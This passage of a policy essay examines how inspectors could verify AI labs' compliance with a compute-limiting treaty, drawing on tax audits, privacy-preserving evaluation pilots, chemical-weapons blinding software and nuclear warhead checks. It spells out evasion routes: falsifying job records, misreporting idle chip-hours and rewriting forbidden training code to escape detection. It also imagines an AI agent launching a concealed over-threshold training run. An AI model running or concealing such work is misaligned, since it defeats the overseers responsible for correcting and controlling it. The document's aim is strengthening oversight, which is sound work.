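| Sales | 0 | +2,300,000 | 2,300,000 | 2,500,000 | 200,000 |

In this invented example, the extract is missing a sale of 200,000 that the customer has not yet paid for. The gap appears twice because every entry affects at least two accounts. The test would not reveal two missing entries that cancelled each other, such as a false sale and its reversal a week later. Auditors can look for those by checking whether any entry numbers are missing.

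An AI inspector could do a similar calculation with the 720,000 chip-hours that a cluster of 1,000 H100s supplies in a 30-day month. If the job records account for 690,000 and the lab reports another 25,000 as idle time, 5,000 are unaccounted for, enough for a training run above the draft agreement's supervision threshold.

The calculation is reliable only if the totals are accurate. An auditor can ask a bank to confirm how much cash a company has, but the figure for a lab's idle time comes from the lab itself. A host could hide the gap by reporting 30,000 idle chip-hours instead of 25,000. A power meter might reveal this if the supposedly idle chips were drawing as much electricity as busy ones, but it would be less useful if the host attributed the missing hours to a permitted job.

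The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has recently paid more attention to these scripts. In 2024 it adopted amendments on what it calls technology-assisted analysis. They apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so audits of the 2026 calendar year are among the first under the new rules.

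The audit evidence standard, AS 1105, already required auditors to test whether the information they relied on from the company was accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over it. The amendments add a rule for electronic information that the company received from someone else, such as a bank statement or a customer's order. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and either check whether the company changed it or test the controls meant to prevent changes. When a script flags items for investigation, the auditor also has to determine whether they indicate an error in the accounts or a weakness in the company's controls.

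At a lab, an inspector could similarly test the system that writes the job records as well as the records themselves. The inspector might submit a known job to the cluster and check that it appears in the register with the right number of chips and running time. This would show that the system logs that job correctly, though a host could still have a way to launch other jobs without logging them.

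### When tax officials may demand source code

Tax officials sometimes want to know how a program calculated a figure, but the program may belong to a software company that is not involved in the audit. Section 7612 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which Congress passed in 1998, therefore restricts demands for the source code of accounting, tax preparation and tax planning software.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can ordinarily obtain such code by summons only when three conditions hold. It must be unable to verify an item on the tax return from the taxpayer's records or by running the finished program on the relevant data. It must identify with reasonable specificity which part of the code it needs. It must also determine that its need outweighs the risk of disclosing trade secrets.

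The section also limits what the IRS can do with software it obtains. The agency must keep the software in a secure place, and it may not remove source code from the owner's premises without the owner's permission or a court order. It may make only the copies it needs for the analysis, and it must return or destroy them afterwards. Outside experts who examine the software must agree in writing not to disclose it. They must also agree not to help develop software for a similar purpose for two years. Willful disclosure in breach of the section is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

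Section 7612 would not protect an AI lab's training code, because it covers only tax and accounting software and excludes code that a taxpayer developed mainly for its own use. But an AI agreement could adopt the section's order of steps, in which the inspector consults records first, then runs the program, and reads a specified part of the source code only if those steps fail.

The two-year restriction also covers what an expert remembers of the code. It would be harder to enforce against an inspector who returned to a rival country after visiting a lab. That country's government could assign the inspector to a secret AI project, and the lab might never find out.

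### How often officials use these powers

French tax officials were slow to use part II of article L47 A. In a 2017 note, almost ten years after the current three-way choice took effect, DGFiP called computerized analysis "still too rare". It tracked the share of on-site audits that used such analysis, but did not give the figure in the note. It also reminded officials to record which option the company had chosen, because audits without that entry were not counted.

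According to the note, some of the difficulty came from a lack of skill. Many officials did not know enough about spreadsheets, and the authority's more powerful analysis program required technical knowledge and regular practice. The DGFiP planned to train 1,000 people a year in a two-day spreadsheet course, and at that rate it would take four years to train everyone who needed it. These findings are old, and the authority may have improved since. Still, they suggest that a legal right to run software on a company's records can go largely unused if too few of the inspectorate's staff can write the questions.

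An AI inspectorate would need rarer skills. Inspectors who check whether a lab split a training run into small jobs have to understand distributed training, and people who do can earn far more at the labs. Sealed software might reduce the number of experts needed, because the two sides could write and test one program and run it at every lab. Someone would still have to maintain it as the labs changed their systems.

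The note also shows how standard formats can go wrong. By 2017 French companies were used to submitting their accounting entries in the required format, but the quality of the contents had recently declined. Officials found placeholder text such as "xxxxx" in the field for document numbers. Some companies had validated entries only after filing their tax returns, or even after learning of the audit. A lab could likewise fill in every required field in its job records but give "experiment" as the purpose of every job. A format therefore needs rules about content and penalties for breaking them.

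### Where the comparison with tax breaks down

An AI agreement could borrow much from tax procedure, including written requests, standard formats, deadlines and penalties for records that no one can analyze. But tax authorities can usually see the underlying data. Even when a French company runs the analysis itself, officials can demand the source files, and a German auditor can insist on a copy from the start. Neither country's system has had to work without that access, so neither is evidence of whether inspectors would accept results alone.

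Companies can tolerate this because tax officials work for the state whose laws protect the companies' secrets. A French company that objects to a request can go to a French court, and an official who leaks its data can be prosecuted in France. If a rival state's officials inspected a lab, no court would bind both governments unless the agreement created one.

Tax officials can also compare a company's records with those of others. A customer's records may reveal a sale that the company deleted, and banks and employers file their own reports. According to the record of a hearing at France's Assemblée nationale, cross-checking the large amount of data that the tax authority receives is one of two main ways to choose whom to audit.

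An experiment inside an AI lab has no customer, so if the lab deletes the job record and the agent transcript, there may be no record of it outside the lab. If the lab rents its chips, though, the cloud provider records how many the lab used and for how long. An inspector could compare the provider's bills with the lab's job records to find missing hours, much as a tax official finds missing sales. But the bills would not show what the chips were doing, and a lab that owns its data center would not receive any.

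## Outside researchers' code, approved and run by the company

A fourth arrangement, which comes from research on social media and medical records, lets outsiders write the program without seeing the real data. The company first supplies fake data in the same format. The researcher writes a program, tests it on the fake data and sends it to the company with an explanation of its purpose. Someone at the company reads the program and approves or rejects it. The company runs approved programs on the real data inside its own systems and releases only the results.

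This resembles the French host-run analysis, except that the company runs the outsider's code instead of writing its own from instructions. It is closer to sealed analysis software than anything in tax practice is, because the outsider has no right to the underlying data.

Several trials of this arrangement used PySyft, a free programming library from the nonprofit OpenMined. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two of them: a study of recommendation algorithms and a rehearsal for government safety tests of AI models. In 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners went further by using PySyft with one of Google's own models.

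### Testing on fake data

Suppose a lab gives an inspector a fake job register, so that the inspector can write a program to add up computing work. One real record and one fake record might look like this:

| Field | Real record (only the lab sees it) | Fake record (the inspector receives it) |
|---|---|---|
| Launched by | agent-07 | user-1 |
| Launcher type | AI agent | AI agent |
| Chips | 1,000 | 8 |
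| Running time | blank (still running) | 2 hours |
| Purpose | new attention method, trial 3 | sample text |

The inspector can write and test the program without learning anything about the lab's research. But every job in the fake register has finished, while the real register includes one that is still running, so its running time is blank. The program might treat the blank as zero and overlook the largest job on the cluster. Or it might stop with an error message that quotes the real record, including the job's purpose. The lab would then have to decide how much of the message to pass on, and the inspector would have to fix the program without seeing what went wrong.

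Fake data can also limit what an inspector thinks to ask. If the lab's fake data leaves out the column that links each job to a saved checkpoint, the inspector may not realize that software could add up ten jobs that belong to one training run. An agreement could list the columns every register must have and require the fake version to include awkward cases, such as unfinished and restarted jobs.

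OpenMined came closest to a search of a lab's records in a demonstration with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. The evaluator wanted to know how much harmful material a language model's training data contained. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* explains that the evaluator used mock data to work out what a query could contain, then analyzed the private data without being able to read it. But the AI lab in the demonstration was fictional, according to OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval*, so the exercise is no evidence that a real lab would agree to such an analysis.

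### Recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

Real companies took part in a project of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of more than 120 governments, online companies and civil society groups formed after a terrorist killed worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. Its members wanted to know whether recommendation algorithms spread extremist content, but concerns about privacy and trade secrets made it difficult to negotiate outside access, according to the UK government's profile *OpenMined*. In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced that they would pay for or support new tools for this research. RNZ (2022) reported that development would take about nine months.

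Dailymotion, a French video platform, joined the first phase in 2023. The data it uploaded to a secure server showed each video's title and tags and how strongly its algorithm recommended the video. To test whether the algorithm favored sexually suggestive videos, the researchers sent Dailymotion their code and an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed both and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

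LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in a user's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, a privacy software project. LinkedIn's data managers limited how much the answers could reveal about individual users. The researchers studied how the algorithm distributed job postings across industries. They found that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10 percent of videos received 75 percent of recommendations, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*. Beers and Toner also mention a collaboration with Twitter, but OpenMined describes results only from LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

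The arrangement avoided a lot of legal work because the researchers never saw the company's data, so they had none of the legal liability that usually comes with receiving it. Beers and Toner write that Dailymotion's pilot needed no extensive legal review.

However, the researchers had to trust the companies to supply complete and accurate data. If Dailymotion had left out its most embarrassing videos, the code would still have run, and its results would have made the company look better. Beers and Toner mention possible future safeguards against owners who delete a model's logs or substitute a different model for the one under audit, but neither of the trials they describe had such safeguards.

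### A rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK government

In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried a harder version in which both sides had something to keep secret. The institute wanted to test an AI model on biology questions without revealing them, since a real test might contain secret information about biological weapons. Anthropic wanted to keep its model private. They put both the model and the questions inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that keeps data from the machine's operator.

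Neither side risked any real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the questions. Staff at Anthropic and the institute then reviewed the code, along with rules for what it could read and who would receive the result, and both organizations had to approve the code before it could run. Each side received a log of every action in the project.

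Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. At that rate, writing and approving a new program for each of the 17 daily flags in the earlier example would take almost eight hours a day, even if the lab were as cooperative as Anthropic was. This is another reason to approve one program and reuse it.

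The trial also exposed problems. The researcher could see the model's entire architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a secret model. Participants had to handle a lot of technical detail and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. In 2026, OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledged that the trial had not achieved its central goal, because neither organization had used the system to protect its actual secrets.

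### Google's 2026 pilot

Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), while Google could not see the test questions. The evaluators were AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI's questions covered weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards, and came from the industry group MLCommons, which had never shown them to any model. The Singapore institute used its own questions about harmful content in a local context.

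Google had a reason to want this secrecy. People will doubt a good score if the company might have trained its model on the test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilot, cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. An endorsement is more convincing if the company provably never saw the questions.

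The design also handles secret code, which is closer to the problem in an AI inspection. Each side shows the other its program but may black out parts of it. Software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. For example, the hidden code might be allowed to add and multiply but not to open a network connection. A lab could use this to hide a valuable one-line method while letting an inspector read the rest.

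But the check only prevents hidden code from leaking the evaluator's questions. The company could still use just addition and multiplication to build a model that gives safer answers than the one it sells, and an evaluator who cannot see the weights would have trouble noticing.

The pilot fell short of the design. Gemini relied on some of Google's proprietary code, which would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check all of it against the list. Google disclosed this, and AVERI agreed to continue. Google also owned the cloud service and helped verify that the enclave was running the right software. AVERI could reasonably accept these conditions from a willing partner, but a treaty inspector would have to consider whether the host had hidden a violation in the uninspected code.

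Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, as in 2024, and put the computing overhead of an enclave below 5 percent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published several months before the announcement, argued that such methods needed large efficiency gains before they could work for the most advanced models. The pilot does not settle this, because its model was small enough to run on a single H100 chip. The largest models need many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work. The pilot is evidence that the procedure can work, but they published no scores, so readers cannot tell what it can find.

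### OpenSAFELY and its public log

OpenSAFELY uses a similar arrangement for the medical records of most people in England. The University of Oxford and its partners built it for the National Health Service in 2020 to study COVID-19. Researchers who use it write their code against dummy data and cannot browse individual patients' records. The code runs on the real records inside the data centers of the companies that already store them for family doctors. Before any table or chart is released, trained checkers look for details that might identify someone.

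The health service approves a project rather than each run of the code. Researchers can therefore correct mistakes and try again without waiting for permission, but they could also run analyses that nobody approved. To discourage this, OpenSAFELY publishes a log of every run on the real data. Researchers can keep their code private while they work but must eventually publish it. Other scientists can then see whether a team tried twenty versions of an analysis and reported only the one with an interesting result.

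In an AI inspection, a log could also show how the lab behaved, if it included every request, refusal and delay as well as the programs that ran. If a lab approved 40 questions but refused the only two about AI agents, other members of the agreement could see the pattern. The log might have to stay private to those members, since a question can reveal what the inspector suspects or how the lab's systems work. The two sides could still publish a digital fingerprint of each entry, so that neither could later change the log without being detected.

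A log of the programs run on the data cannot show whether the data were accurate. Researchers who use OpenSAFELY can mostly rely on its data because doctors enter the records to treat patients, and neither the doctors nor the companies that store the records have much to gain from a particular research result. An AI lab would have a stake in the result of an inspection, because the inspector would be judging the lab by records it wrote itself.

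### What labs and evaluators want from access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, held workshops on outside access to AI models in late 2025. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on these workshops and on discussions with 39 experts, including some from leading labs. Google supported the project, which covered independent evaluators but not government regulators. Labs may therefore have greater fears about a rival state's inspectors than the paper describes.

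Labs worry about model theft and about outsiders learning enough about their training methods to build something similar. They also worry about accidents. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Someone might also find an evaluator's access still open after the work ends. Running the evaluator's code inside the lab reduces most of these risks because the evaluator never has a copy of the model.

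Evaluators complain that they cannot get the information they need. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues found no agreement on what that means. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They describe a form of access that lets evaluators run any process on a model without copying it. PySyft could technically support this, but evaluators cannot freely choose what to run as long as the model's owner must approve each program.

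### When the owner is under suspicion

Suppose an AI agent at a lab has launched a training job above the limit in the earlier example, and the lab wants to hide it. The inspector submits a program that searches the job register for launches by AI agents. The lab can tell from reading the program which entry would reveal the job.

The lab could reject the program on the grounds that it would reveal trade secrets, or spend three weeks asking for small changes. It could also approve the program at once, change "AI agent" to "employee" in the register, and then run it. The program would work correctly and report no violations. An enclave would not reveal the change, because it can show which program ran but not whether the records were true.

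Owner approval therefore protects the lab at every step but leaves the inspector with almost no protection against a dishonest lab. The design is reasonable for its original purpose, because PySyft's developers needed to persuade companies to open their data to researchers, and a company is more willing to take part if it can refuse requests.

Companies that join willingly also have reasons to cooperate. Google wanted a credible test result, and faking one would have defeated that purpose and risked a scandal. Dailymotion could have stayed out of the project. These incentives may be enough for research on willing companies.

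These arrangements fail when an honest answer would hurt the company more than refusing or lying would. A lab that has broken a treaty could face sanctions or lose the right to operate its chips, so its best option is to appear cooperative while hiding the evidence. Even an honest company can stop taking part. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute had worked with Anthropic before, including on the 2024 rehearsal.

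Beers and Toner accept that many owners may be unwilling and suggest legislation as a fallback. They cite a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to provide information for projects vetted by the National Science Foundation. A public body, rather than the company, would then decide whether a question was worth answering.

An AI agreement could replace the host's veto with a limited right to object. The host would have a few days to identify any line of the program that might expose a secret and, as in chemical inspections, to offer an alternative. If the two sides could not agree, a reviewer acceptable to both would decide. This would deal with refusals and delays, but the host could use those days to edit its records.

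## Instruments that measure a secret and report only pass or fail

Arms inspectors have also tried to protect a host's secrets without letting the host read and reject each question. They use an instrument that measures something secret, hides the data, and displays only a result both sides have agreed to show, such as pass or fail. Arms control specialists call the equipment and procedures that do this an information barrier.

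An instrument behind a barrier examines everything it is given, including what the host most wants to protect. It follows rules that the two sides agreed beforehand, so nobody decides during the inspection what the inspector may see. In redaction, by contrast, a person reads a document and decides what to hide, and in the PySyft arrangement, company staff read each new program before running it.

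Chemical inspectors have used a simple version of these instruments in working factories. Nuclear specialists have designed stricter versions for plutonium and warheads, but these exist only as prototypes and experiments.

### Naming only the listed chemicals

The chemical inspectors' main instrument, described in Forman and Gregg's *Chemical Analysis in Verification* (2014), combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. A machine injects about a thousandth of a milliliter of the sample into the chromatograph, which separates the chemicals so that they come out one after another. The spectrometer then records each chemical's spectrum, and a computer identifies the chemical by comparing its spectrum with a library of known ones. The instrument can easily identify a chemical at one part per million, equivalent to four drops of ink in a 200-liter barrel.

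Such a sensitive instrument could also reveal how a company makes its products. Traces of starting materials and by-products remain in a finished chemical, often at less than 1 percent of the main signal. OPCW's *TWG on Chemical Forensics End of Mandate Report* (2026) describes how investigators can use these traces to work out how someone made a chemical weapon. A pesticide or medicine would carry similar traces, so an inspector with the full results might be able to reconstruct a legal but secret process.

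The commission that prepared for the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore required equipment that would identify "chemicals relevant to the purpose of the inspection" and suppress all other detections. *A Data Analysis Routine to Protect Confidential Information During GC-MS Analysis* (McGuire and Martin, 1996) quotes this requirement and describes an early attempt to meet it at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The program, MASK, compared each spectrum with a library of about 70 spectra of compounds related to chemical weapons. It divided the results into five-minute slots and shaded the ones that contained a match. The analyst could open a shaded slot but never saw the complete results.

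In soil with traces of the nerve agent VX, MASK identified both VX and one of its breakdown products. But it still leaked a little information, because when the analyst opened a shaded slot, the screen showed the signal from everything in that slot, including any unlisted chemical that the program did not name.

A second test exposed a worse problem. MASK found none of the three known chemicals that the researchers had added to a liquid, though an ordinary analysis found all of them. MASK required a match score of at least 0.750, and a strong background signal had pushed all three scores below that. An analyst who could see the full results would have subtracted the background, but MASK hid them. It detected the chemicals only after the researchers lowered the required score to 0.150, which they acknowledged an inspector could not do in a real inspection.

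Later software deals with the background automatically. Stein's *An Integrated Method for Spectrum Extraction and Compound Identification from GC/MS Data* describes a method that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed to identify chemical weapons. The method estimates the noise, finds each chemical in the results, separates its spectrum from overlapping ones, and only then compares that spectrum with the library. In Stein's tests, it identified compounds about as well as a conventional analysis.

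The institute's program, AMDIS, became part of the inspectors' equipment. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for American companies, calls it "blinding" software. The inspectors and the host first agree which listed chemicals to look for. In outline, the program then does this:

```
for each spectrum in the sample:
    compare it with the chemicals on the agreed list
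    if the best match scores above 80 percent:
        show the name of that chemical
    otherwise:
        show nothing
```

Before the inspectors arrive, a company can install AMDIS and the inspectors' library on its own instrument to see what the software would reveal. An AI lab could likewise run the agreed program on its own records before an inspection.

By July 2014, inspectors had carried out 68 sampling missions at plants that handle chemicals on the second of the treaty's three lists. Some companies require the restricted mode, while others allow a wider analysis. These missions resemble a treaty inspection of an AI lab much more closely than the trials with willing companies do, because a plant cannot refuse the inspection altogether.

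### Who maintains the list

The restricted mode protects companies because the library covers so little of chemistry. Forman and Gregg counted more than 5,000 chemicals in it in 2014. Between 1993 and then, scientists had registered over 110 million other compounds and sequences, and they were adding about 15,000 a day. OPCW (2026) gave no newer total when it released version 28 of the library in January.

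Inspectors cannot add an entry on their own. OPCW's laboratory and its partner laboratories supply the data, and a Validation Group of outside experts reviews them. The group's coordinators at its September 2025 meeting came from the United States, Russia and Germany (OPCW, *Report of the Sixtieth Meeting of the Validation Group*, 2025). The group sends approved entries to the Director-General, who asks the Executive Council of member states to accept them (OPCW, 2024). OPCW then releases a new version about once a year.

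As a further safeguard for the host, inspectors can load a smaller part of the database for a particular visit, and they need the host state's agreement to search for relevant chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists. These include by-products and breakdown products that might show a listed chemical had once been present.

An AI agreement could set up a similar group to decide which training methods a program may search for. But the procedure is slow. In September 2025 the Validation Group recommended spectra for 29 chemicals from a single family that the treaty's members had added to its lists in 2019. Each variant needs its own entry in the library, and a plant could make a variant that has not been added yet.

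An OPCW overview from around 2014 lists this gap among the limits of the agency's sampling. It calls process impurities and false positives the biggest challenge, because wrongly finding a listed chemical could damage relations between countries and the inspectors' credibility. It also warns that the restricted mode can prevent analysts from fully identifying a sample's contents. A clean result therefore means the software found none of the chemicals it searched for, but the plant could still be making something else the treaty forbids.

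### Eight portions of each sample

The inspectors also prepare for disputes before they know the result by dividing each sample into eight portions. In OPCW's version, the host state keeps one as a reference, the inspectors analyze two on site, and five remain for other laboratories. The American guide allocates them slightly differently, with one in the joint custody of the inspectors and the government team that accompanies them.

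If the on-site result is unclear, at least two independent laboratories analyze further portions of the sample. The host can test the portion it kept, so it doesn't have to accept an accusation based on a single instrument. US law further protects American plants by forbidding their samples to leave the country for analysis. The guide names two approved US laboratories that could analyze them.

An AI agreement could adopt the idea more easily in one respect, because digital copies are identical and nobody can argue that one portion was contaminated. But the inspector could not take away a copy of a lab's records, because it could contain every method the lab has developed, whereas a chemical sample is typically a few milliliters or grams of material from one part of a plant.

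The lab could instead keep one copy and store another on its premises under both sides' seals. If the lab disputed a flag, a second program written by a different team could analyze the sealed copy and might reveal a mistake in the first.

### Checking whether plutonium passes a threshold

Nuclear inspectors have designed barriers for objects they may not see at all. An attribute check, for example, tests whether an object has an agreed property, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium, and shows the inspector only a yes or no.

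The best-known attempt was the Trilateral Initiative, a joint effort by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 1996 to 2002. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the two countries wanted to place material from nuclear weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in classified form. But the agency's usual instruments would have revealed details of weapon design.

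Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the instrument that the three parties specified. It measured the neutrons and gamma rays that a closed container gave off and used them to answer three questions:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as it is in material made for weapons?
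- Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

The negotiators had not yet set the mass threshold and expected it to depend on the stockpile. After material passed the check, inspectors would have sealed and monitored it, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*.

The specification left the computers few ways to leak secret data. They had no hard drives and as little software as possible, stored on chips that nobody could rewrite. Secret data stayed in memory that loses its contents without power. An operator could press a few switches but not type commands, and data could cross the barrier in only one direction. If anyone tried to get inside the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate device called the security watchdog cut the power and erased the data.

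The instrument also had an open mode, in which inspectors could see all the data from unclassified material. The measuring equipment received no signal indicating which mode was on, so an inspector who had seen it work correctly in open mode had some reason to expect the same in secure mode. But the unclassified test material could be quite unlike the weapon components, so the team also proposed an electronic simulator that would imitate the detectors' signals.

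American teams built two prototypes and found that the barrier made faults very hard to trace. Some intermittent faults occurred only in secure mode, when the instrument displayed only OK or not OK. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes to the host alone on a private display, connected by a one-way link so that the host could not use it to interfere.

Sealed analysis software would benefit from the same arrangement. An error message that quotes a secret job record is harmless if only the host reads it, since the host already has the record. The inspector would still have to trust the host to report the cause of the error honestly, but could ask for another run to check that the problem was gone.

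The Trilateral Initiative ended with its instrument still a prototype. Britain and Norway later jointly developed their own information barrier. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo followed that project as outside observers and describe it in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010).

Attribute checks have a weakness that better engineering cannot fix. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly what it can remove without failing. If the threshold is two kilograms of plutonium and a component contains four, the host could remove almost half and still pass.

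### Checking whether two warheads match

A template check makes this harder by comparing the object with a reference the inspector already trusts. An instrument records a detailed fingerprint of each, and the object passes if the two are nearly the same. The comparison could reveal that someone had removed material or presented a different type of warhead. But the fingerprints contain design secrets, and Glaser and colleagues argue that the barrier needed to protect them makes an instrument complicated and hard for either side to trust.

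In one proposed comparison, the detectors never record the secret fingerprint. The comparison draws on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. Cryptographers normally use these proofs on digital data, as an AI lab would.

Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair, using a new number for every pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles. Bob still does not know how many came from the bags, because he never counted those two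 buckets before Alice added to them.

If the bags were unequal, Alice could put extra marbles in one bucket to hide the difference. But she would escape detection only if Bob left that pair until last, a one-in-ten chance. Repeating the procedure makes cheating less likely to succeed.

For warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. A neutron beam passes through each object onto an array of detectors, which the host has loaded beforehand with secret random values. In the 2012 version each detector counts from 0 to 7 and then starts again at 0. One detector might record this:

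| | Reference warhead | Matching warhead | Altered warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret starting value | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Amount the beam adds | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Final value the inspector sees | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The inspector sees that the matching warhead gives the same final value as the reference and the altered one does not. A final value of 1 reveals nothing about the warhead, because any amount from 0 to 7 could have produced it from some starting value. An altered warhead's result does reveal how it differs from the reference, so the method protects an honest host's secrets better than a cheating host's.

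The host could cheat by loading different starting values to make an altered warhead match. In Glaser's (2015) version, the host loads two arrays, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use for the reference and which for the warhead under test. If the host has prepared one array for an altered warhead, the inspector might use it on the reference and detect the cheating. Glaser puts the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

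In computer simulations, the comparison detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the replacement of plutonium with lead. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) presented the idea and suggested that similar methods could compare other confidential data. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reported that Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton later compared real objects this way. A rival MIT design, in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), protects the secret with physical encryption that needs no electronics or software.

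All these template checks depend on an authentic reference. If the host supplied a fake warhead as the reference and an identical fake for the test, the two would match.

### Which lab questions fit these designs

Some questions about an AI lab's records closely resemble these checks, but the most important ones do not:

| Question about the lab | Closest design | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Did any training run exceed 10^22 operations? | Attribute check | Grouping related jobs |
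| Are too many chip-hours unexplained? | Attribute check | The lab reports its own idle time |
| Did the lab run only approved models? | Template check | Even a small permitted change alters the file |
| Did the lab run the code that inspectors approved? | Template check | Someone must read the code before approving it |
| Does any code use a method on a forbidden list? | Chemical library | The same method can take many forms |
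| Did anyone develop an important new method? | None | The method is on no list |
| Did a person choose the experiment? | None | The records may not show who decided |

Attribute checks suit counting questions better than they suit plutonium in one way. A mass threshold is only a rough sign that a weapon component is complete, so a host can remove some material and still pass. If a treaty sets a limit of 10^22 operations, the threshold is the rule itself, so a lab that stops just below it has complied.

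Approved code is also easier to compare than warheads, because copies of a file are identical, while warheads of the same type differ slightly and their check has to allow for manufacturing variations. Software can compare short digital fingerprints of the files without displaying their contents. The inspectorate can trust the reference because it can keep the fingerprint from the day it approved the code.

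In both cases, though, the software examines records, and a host can easily edit a job record. The nuclear and chemical instruments examine the material itself, and a host cannot make VX produce the spectrum of a harmless solvent.

A search for forbidden methods has a further problem, because code has no stable spectrum. The residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output, could appear in any of these forms:

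```
output = input + layer(input)
output = sum([layer(input), input])
output = 1 * input + 1 * layer(input)
```

All three do the same thing, but a program that searched for the first line would miss the other two. The program could instead run each piece of code and compare the outputs, but a host could defeat that by changing the last line to multiply the input by 0.99, which would alter every output while probably keeping most of the benefit. Better software cannot remove the problem completely, because Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no program can decide in every case whether two other programs behave identically.

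A chemist can also change a molecule slightly, as the 29 related entries in the chemical database show. But each new molecule has its own fixed spectrum, and the chemist has to make it and test whether it still works as a weapon. An AI agent could rewrite a training method hundreds of times in an afternoon and test every version automatically.

The chemical software reports nothing about substances outside its library. This protects a plant's trade secrets, because nearly all such substances are legal, but the same design would be a greater weakness in an AI lab than in a chemical plant. A rule against automated AI research is aimed largely at methods nobody has seen before, and software limited to a library of known methods would miss them.

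An allowlist of approved training code would avoid this, because the software would compare code with approved templates instead of searching for an unknown method. But it would also flag harmless new methods, so the inspectorate would have to examine every permitted improvement the lab wanted to use. For early experiments, in which researchers may change their code many times a day, this requirement could amount to a ban on research.

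An AI reviewer could judge unfamiliar code without a list, but nobody can calibrate its judgment as precisely as an instrument that measures mass. Under the inspectors' guide for American plants, inspectors analyze a known mixture of chemicals before and after the samples to show that the instrument is working. The parties could likewise test the reviewer on code with known violations, though finding those would be weaker evidence that it would recognize a new method.

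A barrier would also hide the reviewer's reasons. When the models that Jin and Chen tested invented a requirement, their explanations exposed the mistake. An inspector who saw only "fail" could not tell this mistake from a real violation. A private display like the one Langner and colleagues proposed could show the explanation to the lab, which could point to the invented requirement and request a review by the second program.

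## How each side comes to trust the tool

A display that shows only "pass" or "fail" gives neither side much evidence of what the program did. A lab might suspect the program of storing its training code where inspectors could retrieve it later, while an inspector might suspect the program of printing "pass" whatever it reads. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes the same two dangers in warhead inspections, where an information barrier protects the warhead's design but hidden functions in the barrier could leak secrets or clear fake warheads. Somebody therefore has to verify the barrier's own software and electronics.

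### Certification and authentication

In arms control, certification is the host's assurance that a tool reveals nothing beyond the agreed answer, and authentication is the inspector's assurance that the tool is the agreed one and its reports are true. To provide both assurances, the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* requires each party to approve the equipment as matching an agreed specification, unable to acquire sensitive information, and restricted to agreed tasks.

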